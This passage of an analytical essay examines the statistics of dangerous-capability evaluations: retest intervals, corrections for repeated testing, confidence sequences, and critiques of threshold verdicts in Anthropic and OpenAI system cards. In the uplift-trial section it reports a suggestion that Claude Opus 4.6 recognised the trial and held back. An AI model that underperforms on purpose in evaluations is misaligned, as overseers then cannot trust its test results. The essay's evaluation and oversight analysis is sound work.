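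METR applied a two-stage idea to policy in an example protocol from 2024. METR suggested setting cautious alarm levels for a first set of tests, because a developer whose model reaches one can pause and gather more information. The developer would often then build better, more targeted tests before adopting expensive safeguards. METR also warned that developers might design this second set of tests to produce the result they wanted.

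### How soon to test again

Suppose the model at 24.0 is the developer's newest. Its upper limit is 15.3%, so it is below the threshold, but a larger model might not be. If the true score can rise by at most s percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, the developer should test again before compute has grown by a factor of

10^((c − u) / s),

where c is the threshold and u is the upper limit, both in percent. With a cap of 40 points, the factor is 10^(4.7/40), or about 1.3.

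The table shows how much the cap matters for two of the invented models:

| Assumed cap (points per tenfold increase in compute) | Retest factor for the model at 24.0 | Retest factor for the model at 23.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.9 | 35 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 40 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

More attempts help less than a lower cap. Under the 40-point cap, 2,000 attempts with the same 11% score would raise the factor for the model at 24.0 from 1.3 to 1.6. Even knowing that the true score was exactly 11% would raise the factor to only 1.7.

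The invented data do not establish a cap of 40 points per unit. The measured score rises by 36 points per unit between 25.0 and 25.5, but because of noise the true average could be about 50, and the score could rise faster than the average over part of that interval. If an ability appears abruptly, as induction did in Howe's small models, no useful cap exists.

A cap in percentage points is also crude for low scores, which usually rise slowly. A developer could instead cap the rise in log-odds at 2 per unit, slightly more than the steepest rise measured in the invented data. With that cap, the factor would be about 1.45 for the model at 24.0 and nearly 7 for the one at 23.0.

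A developer may prefer to fix the testing interval and calculate the safety margin it needs. To wait until compute has doubled, with a cap of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, it needs an upper limit below 20 − 20 × log10(2) = 14%, or 19 or fewer successes in 200 attempts. With a cap of 40 points, the upper limit has to be below 8%, or nine or fewer successes. The developer has to add any allowance for better elicitation to this margin.

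In its protocol, METR judged that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe (more than 0.1%), even after up to fourfold further scaling. For the invented model at 24.0, waiting for a fourfold increase would require assuming that the score rises by less than 8 points per unit. Under a cap of 40 points per unit, no test result could justify waiting that long, because even a score of zero could rise by 24 points.

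The protocol was only an example for developers. METR's newer estimates, which use a different formula, put leading models far above the protocol's one-hour limit. Anthropic's current policy does not attach a test score to its chemical and biological thresholds, so outsiders cannot calculate how much margin a testing interval leaves.

Since post-training and better tools can also raise scores, a developer needs to limit the time between tests as well as the increase in compute. At METR's shortest doubling time, 89 days, time horizons would double between quarterly tests.

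### Testing every release

Frequent testing shortens delays but creates more chances for a false alarm. If ten releases in a row are just below the 20% threshold, each with a 4.9% chance of reaching the 50 successes needed to pass, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. With twenty it is about 63%. (The lower bound on the first crossing doesn't have this problem.)

If a developer knows in advance that it will test ten releases, it can give each one an error rate of 0.5%. A model then needs 56 successes to pass. For an indefinite series, the developer can give the k-th release an error rate of 5% / (k(k + 1)). These rates never total more than 5%, however long the series continues, but the tenth release needs 61 successes. A model with a true score of 30% has a 95% chance of reaching 50 successes, a 75% chance of reaching 56 and only a 47% chance of reaching 61. The correction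 therefore reduces false alarms but can delay the detection of a model that has crossed the threshold.

Foo and Chang measured a similar problem in simulations with 40 types of patient, all with a true risk exactly at the threshold. Ordinary 95% intervals wrongly put at least one type above or below the threshold in 18.9% of simulations with one look at the data, and in 76.2% with 20 looks. Their correction for 20 planned looks made the intervals 24% wider than the correction for one look. It reduced the error rate to about 0.4%, much lower than the intended 5%, because the results were strongly correlated across looks and patient types. Separate tests of new models are usually less correlated, so the same correction would be less conservative.

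### Intervals that stay valid at every look

A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after each attempt, and the chance that any of these intervals misses the true value is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason, which suits repeated testing of a single model. Under METR's protocol, developers must either repeat a test until the 95% interval, corrected for early stopping, is below the threshold, or treat the model as above it. A confidence sequence already includes that correction.

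The drawback is a wider interval. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. A common type of confidence sequence extends at least 3.0, which makes it more than 50% wider even at the sample size for which the tester has tuned it. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) describes a narrower alternative that is valid only up to a planned maximum sample size. Its formula gives about 2.7 standard errors on each side for a tester who first looks after 500 attempts and stops by 2,000. The paper also offers a version that is wider at early looks and narrower near the end, which suits a tester who expects to use all the planned attempts. Both versions rely on large-sample approximations, so neither is suitable for a model with no successes or very few.

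These intervals are for one fixed true score, but each new model has its own. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that allows the true score to change. The test was designed to monitor AI systems in use, but its logic also works for a series of releases.

The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that attempts will succeed. With a moderate bet and a 20% threshold, each success multiplies the stake by 1.4 and each failure by 0.9. If the true score is 20%, the average multiplier is

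0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1,

so the stake isn't expected to grow. If no release has a true score above 20%, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many releases the developer tests. Reaching 20 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that some release so far has exceeded the threshold. The guarantee requires fresh tasks, because earlier successes on a repeated task would make another success more likely.

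In the invented data, betting on every attempt would lose almost the entire stake on the small models. Even after the successes at 25.5 and 26.0, the stake would be less than a billionth of its starting value. Timans and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the bet to past results and betting nothing when those results are below the limit.

A tester could do something similar by watching each model's first 50 attempts and betting on the other 150 only if more than 20% of those 50 succeeded. If the invented successes are spread evenly, the tester bets on the model at 24.5 and the stake falls to 0.15. The tester next bets on the model at 25.5, and the stake reaches 20 after about 100 betting attempts, compared with about 60 without the earlier loss.

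In their experiments, Timans and colleagues found the same trade-off. A simple running average detected problems sooner than the betting methods but raised too many false alarms, while the betting methods kept false alarms within the allowed level. Detection was faster when the score was further above the limit.

### Gaps in the tests

Testing every release on time doesn't help if the tests are poor at detecting the relevant level of capability. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the resulting delay in detection. It places capabilities on a single scale of danger and gives the tests a detection rate r at each level. If r is constant, then once the danger level is g units above the threshold, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is e^(−rg).

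Good tests just above the threshold matter a great deal. In the paper's illustration, danger rises by one unit per time step from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. With a detection rate of 2, the average delay is half a time step. With a rate of 0.5, the average delay is about 1.5 steps, and the tests have an 8% chance of never detecting the crossing. If funding runs out and both rates fall to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never detecting it rises to about 9% for the tests that started at 2 and 41% for those that started at 0.5.

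However, if developers test only near a distant threshold, they can't see the trend towards it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimated level and harder ones. Their numbers are illustrative, and they found it difficult to estimate detection rates for real evaluations. Their model also has no false alarms, so extra tests never make its results worse. Real developers must weigh shorter delays against the accumulating errors described above.

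Evaluators with limited budgets often drop the hardest tasks first, because those cost the most to run. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated this using METR's time-horizon data, in which tasks that took humans twice as long cost about twice as much to run. The simulation tested a new model every three months from 2025 to 2030, with time horizons doubling about every seven months. The threshold was a time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days. A full test included tasks across the range where the model's success rate fell from 90% to 10%, and tests with smaller budgets left out the hardest tasks first.

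Bova compared two ways of scoring the results. One adds up success rates at different difficulty levels and gives harder levels more weight. It worked only with close to the full budget. As the budget shrank, detection came later and the score became more likely never to reach the threshold. For example, five levels with weights of 1 to 5 give a maximum score of 15. If the threshold is 9 and the developer drops the two hardest levels, the maximum falls to 6, so no model can reach the threshold.

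A simple success rate has the opposite problem, because removing hard tasks raises it. If the invented model at 25.0 solved none of the 40 hardest tasks, dropping them would raise its score from 17% to 21%.

The other method fits a logistic curve to success by task length, as METR does, and it detected the crossing promptly even after large budget cuts. Bova recommends using it more widely. But the simulation generated its results from logistic curves with a single fixed slope, although the slopes in the real data varied considerably. The simulated results therefore followed the shape the method assumes, which let it extrapolate from easy tasks to missing hard ones. Fithian found that difficulty does not rise steadily with task length, which is a reason to doubt that real results would follow that shape.

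## Judging published claims that a threshold has or has not been reached

Developers usually publish their conclusion about whether a new model has reached a threshold in a system card, a document that describes the model and its test results. The reader has to judge whether the reported score and cut-off support that conclusion. This depends on where the burden of proof lies. A developer can apply safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out that the model has reached the threshold, or it can wait until tests show that it has.

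### Two decision rules and their costs

On the invented test, the "cannot rule out" rule triggers safeguards from 31 successes in 200 attempts, and the "has reached" rule from 50.

| True score of the model | Chance of safeguards under "cannot rule out" | Chance of safeguards under "has reached" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | practically 0 |
| 15% | 45% | below 0.1% |
| 20% | 96% | 5% |
| 25% | above 99.9% | 53% |
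| 30% | practically 100% | 95% |

The first rule often restricts models somewhat below the threshold, while the second often leaves models above it unprotected, including 47% of those with a true score of 25%.

To compare these errors, let M be the cost of leaving a capable model unprotected, F the cost of restricting a model that is below the threshold, and p the probability that the model has reached it. Safeguards have the lower expected cost when

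p > F / (F + M).

If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should act once p exceeds 5%. Waiting until p exceeds 95% makes sense only if a false alarm costs 19 times as much as a miss, which is implausible for weapons that could kill large numbers of people. (Confidence levels are not such probabilities, so neither rule corresponds exactly to these figures.)

The "has reached" rule also rewards weak testing. With only ten attempts, a model must succeed five times before its lower limit reaches 20%, and a model with a true score of 30% succeeds fewer than five times in 85% of such tests. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, ten attempts can never show that a model is below the threshold, because even ten failures leave an upper limit of 26%. A developer who wants to avoid safeguards therefore has a reason to run more attempts.

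The best argument for requiring proof that a model has crossed a threshold is that tests become too easy. Once every new model passes the existing tests, nobody can use them to rule out a crossing, so a rule that requires safeguards until a crossing is ruled out restricts every model, dangerous or not. Those restrictions can do harm, for instance when a model refuses to help a legitimate virologist. Proof is also the right standard for imposing a penalty or publicly stating that a model has a capability. A developer can follow both rules by applying safeguards when it can't rule out a crossing and announcing a crossing only when it has shown one.

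### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

For the lower biological thresholds, developers took precautions before they had proof that a model had reached them. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Anterola and colleagues record that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology while stating that it lacked definitive evidence.

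OpenAI used similar language about cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it designated Astra its first model at that level. The August statement meant that the evidence was inconclusive. Reading it as an announcement that Astra had crossed the threshold would date the crossing 25 days before OpenAI declared it.

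The practice is less consistent at higher thresholds. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that its automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the higher biological threshold or the threshold for automated AI research. It nevertheless concluded from other evidence that the model was below both. It placed the model in a "gray zone" for AI research and, without declaring that threshold crossed, prepared a report on sabotage risks, one of the precautions that crossing it would have required.

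The conclusion about AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reports that none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five because several of their other answers seemed inconsistent with these, and found that they had either misjudged what the question asked or become more pessimistic on reflection.

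The five may well have been mistaken. But Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the eleven who answered no, so the recheck could only lower the count. Anthropic also set no cut-off for the survey in advance. Even if we accept the final count of 0 out of 16 and treat the respondents as a random sample, the upper limit on the share of staff who would answer yes is 17%.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for cyber capabilities that would need no such judgment. A model would reach it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at least once, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released the same month, completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

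The floor needs a fixed number of attempts, because a model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Ten attempts are also too few to rank the two models reliably, since a split at least this favourable to Mythos Preview would occur about 8% of the time if they were equally good.

### Anthropic's expert uplift trials

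Uplift is how much access to a model improves people's results. In Anthropic's virology trials, PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. One group could use the model, and a control group had only the internet. Uplift is the first group's average score divided by the control group's. Anterola and colleagues report an uplift of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just short of a pre-registered signal of 2. They report that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

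Both ratios match the card for Opus 4.5, in which Anthropic also explains what the signal was for. It belonged to the higher threshold, then called CBRN-4, which concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic had already applied the safeguards for the lower threshold, so those did not depend on whether the uplift exceeded 2. Anthropic had registered an uplift above 2 only as an important sign of growing capabilities, so it would not have meant that the model had reached CBRN-4. The assisted group could also have triggered the signal by averaging fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18, any one of which would probably make a protocol unworkable.

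| Model | Time allowed | Average score with the model | Uplift | Critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.668, later given as 0.61 | 1.97 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | none stated | 6.6 |

Anthropic's description of these trials does not give the number of experts or a confidence interval for the uplift. Anthropic's other trials had small groups, which suggests these did too. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists 8 to 10 people per group for a separate trial on acquiring bioweapons, and a creative biology trial for Opus 4.6 split 20 biologists into two groups.

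Suppose the virology trial for Opus 4.5 also had ten experts per group, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. The control group's average follows from the published figures, since 0.668 / 1.97 = 0.339. If the true uplift were 2, the assisted average would be twice the control average. The measured difference is 0.668 − 2 × 0.339 = −0.010, and its standard error is

0.15 × √((1 + 2²) / 10) = 0.106.

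The result is a tenth of a standard error below the signal. Fieller's method gives a 90% interval for the uplift of about 1.5 to 2.6. A trial of this size could rule out a doubling only if the measured uplift was below about 1.5, and could show a doubling only if it was above about 2.5. The 1.32 that Anthropic reports for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, would be low enough to rule out a doubling, but 1.82 and 1.97 would neither rule it out nor show it.

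To separate 1.97 from 2, the number of experts per group, n, would have to satisfy

1.645 × 0.15 × √(5 / n) < 0.0102,

which takes about 2,900 experts in each group. If individual scores varied half as much, it would still take more than 700. The rise from 1.82 to 1.97 is no better established. With the same assumptions for both trials, it is about a third of a standard error, and two equally helpful models would produce a rise at least that large nearly 40% of the time.

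Anthropic nevertheless counted Opus 4.5 as below the cut-off in this trial. This follows neither of the two decision rules, because it compares the measured value with the cut-off without a margin for error. Anthropic argues that it set the cut-off very conservatively, and that writing a protocol may correlate poorly with carrying it out in a laboratory. These are reasonable arguments for using the trial as a cheap early warning. But the result was close to the cut-off, so the trial is only weak evidence that the model was below the threshold.

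The evidence for the apparent dip at Opus 4.6 is weaker still. In the later card, the assisted groups scored 0.50 with two days, 0.52 with three and 0.61 with four. Scores rose and critical failures fell as the time allowed increased. Anthropic notes that the different conditions may explain some of the differences, and Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial and held back. In the creative biology trial, both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 roughly doubled the control group's score, with no significant difference between them.

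Anthropic also gave Opus 4.5 a lower score in the second card than in the first. If the control group's average stayed at 0.339, the revised score of 0.61 would reduce the uplift from 1.97 to 1.80, slightly below the figure for Opus 4, and the series would show no rise.

Another weakness of using a ratio as a threshold is that it depends on how well the control group does. The control average implied by Anthropic's figures rose from 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial to 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial, probably because the experts had more time. If the maximum score is 1 and the control group averages more than 0.5, an uplift of 2 is impossible, however capable the model is.

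In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic no longer used the signal of 2 for this trial, and it lowered the cut-off for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, saying that the new figure better represented the problems people would face in the laboratory. It had warned in the earlier card that it might update the cut-offs. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its system card. That average would have met the old cut-off but was far from meeting the new one. The new cut-off may be better, but a reader who sees only the latest card would not learn that a model had met the old one.

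### A threshold on the rate of progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that outsiders could check: a model causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They derived it from the wording of OpenAI's and Anthropic's own thresholds. OpenAI's requires a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's requires a doubled rate of progress, measured over a year. Three months at five times the usual rate produce 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double the rate produces 24 months' worth, so each adds 12 months' worth beyond the usual amount. The two companies' thresholds match in this way only if "several months" means three and both companies start from the same trend.

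Anterola and colleagues then apply the threshold to Mythos Preview, using scores on a capability index that they read from a chart:

| Period | Scores | Gain | Time between releases | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 122 to 138 | 16 points | 357 days | 16.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 145 to 161 | 16 points | 134 days | 43.6 points |

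The ratio of the two rates is 43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66. Because the gains are equal, this is also the ratio of the two periods in days, 357 / 134. A ratio of 5 would have required a gain of 30 points in the same 134 days, for a score of 175. Anterola and colleagues skip Opus 4.6 because Anthropic released it only 61 days before Mythos Preview, which is too short for their rule. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead gives a ratio of 3.29, also below 5.

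They give no confidence interval for the ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 2 points. Each gain of 16 points then has a standard error of 2 × √2 = 2.8. Fieller's 90% interval for the ratio of the two gains is 0.65 to 1.53, and multiplying by 357 / 134 gives 1.7 to 4.1 for the ratio of the rates. Under this assumption, the interval excludes 5, so Mythos Preview did not cross the proposed threshold, but it includes 2, so whether the rate had doubled remains unclear. The upper end stays below 5 if each score's standard error is less than about 2.8 points, and the lower end exceeds 2 only if it is less than about 1.4.

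The interval covers only noise in the scores, but the ratio also depends on the choice of baseline. A comment on the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes a trend of 13.6 points per year that Anthropic later fitted to eight of its models. Using that trend as the baseline gives a ratio of 3.2, if those scores are comparable. *Overview*, from the same online summary, reports that Anthropic's calculations for the Mythos Preview card gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend. That range is about as wide as the one from noise, and it also includes 2.

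The index is hard for outsiders to reproduce. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the scores come from the company's own version of a public index. The company also controls the release dates. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 45 days later with the same score, the ratio would have been 2.0 instead of 2.66. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the dates on which models became available internally, and they suggest outside audits in case a company delays a release to stay below the threshold.

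### Was AI the cause?

Anthropic's doubling criterion has two parts, and the ratio is relevant to only one. In the April 2026 wording that Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic must observe or expect AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI. Automated research or engineering must also be a plausible explanation for much of that increase, as opposed to extra staff or compute.

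The first part compares the pace of progress with what it would be if AI contributed little to research, rather than with the past pace. Until the July revision, even a constant pace could therefore count as a doubling. No index can measure how fast progress would have been without AI, so a historical trend is only a stand-in.

The second part is easy to meet because it requires only that automation be a plausible cause. According to *Overview*, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model, and attributed the faster progress to advances by human researchers. That attribution does not rule out a crossing, because automation could still be a substantial cause if the researchers relied heavily on AI to make those advances. The relevant evidence would show how long the same work would have taken without AI tools.

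Outsiders rarely see such evidence. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received a nonpublic document from Anthropic that included some results of internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers without such material can check the index calculation but must largely trust the claim about what caused the acceleration. Anterola and colleagues would avoid this problem by acting on faster progress whatever its cause, since it also leaves less time to prepare for other dangers. This is a good reason to tie safeguards to the rate alone, although reaching the threshold would then no longer show that AI was automating research.

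In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for AI-driven acceleration, while METR considered it plausible that the company's models of that month had crossed it. In September, Anthropic described METR's external testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own assessment. Such consistency can mean very little when the evidence is imprecise, since an interval of 1.7 to 4.1 is consistent with both a doubling and a smaller increase.

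### Checks for a reader

Most of the faults in these cases are visible to a reader with a calculator and the previous system card.

- Look at the exact verdict. "We could not show that the model has reached the threshold" is much weaker than "the model has not reached it". The fault to look for is a failed proof presented as proof of the opposite.
- Find out which threshold the cut-off belongs to. Otherwise it is easy to mistake an early warning, such as an uplift of 2, for the capability threshold itself.
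- Work out the score limit from the counts. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45 hard programming problems, just below its cut-off of 50%. If the problems stand for a larger set, the upper limit is about 60%. This check reveals a measured score that the developer has treated as if it were exact.
- Check whether the score is an average or a maximum. Anthropic reports the highest score from any version of the model on its automated biological tests. That is cautious when the claim is that the model falls short. When the claim is that it has passed, the highest score may be a lucky run.
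- Compare the test conditions for successive models, including the time allowed, the tools and the control group. A change in any of them can create a trend, or a dip, that has nothing to do with the models.
- Look up old results in the new card. This is how the second score for Opus 4.5 comes to light, along with the change in the cut-off for critical failures. A reader can then apply the old cut-off to the new model.
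- Compare the prose with the numbers. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic describes the model's results on two virology tasks as exceeding those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on the first task the scores were 0.845 and 0.89. The text reports an improvement that did not happen.
- Check which version of the model the developer tested. Anthropic ran its uplift trials on an earlier version of Opus 4.5 without safety training, and relied on automated tests to argue that the released model was equally capable. Without such a comparison, the verdict may apply to a different model.
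- Repeat any calculation about trends with another baseline and another starting model. If the verdict changes, it depends on the analyst's choices more than on the data.
- Ask whose answers the developer rechecked. Corrections that all push the result in one direction suggest that nobody looked for errors on the other side.
- Look for a result that would have changed the verdict, stated before the test. If there is none, the verdict is a judgment by the company, and the scores beside it may have had little influence on it.
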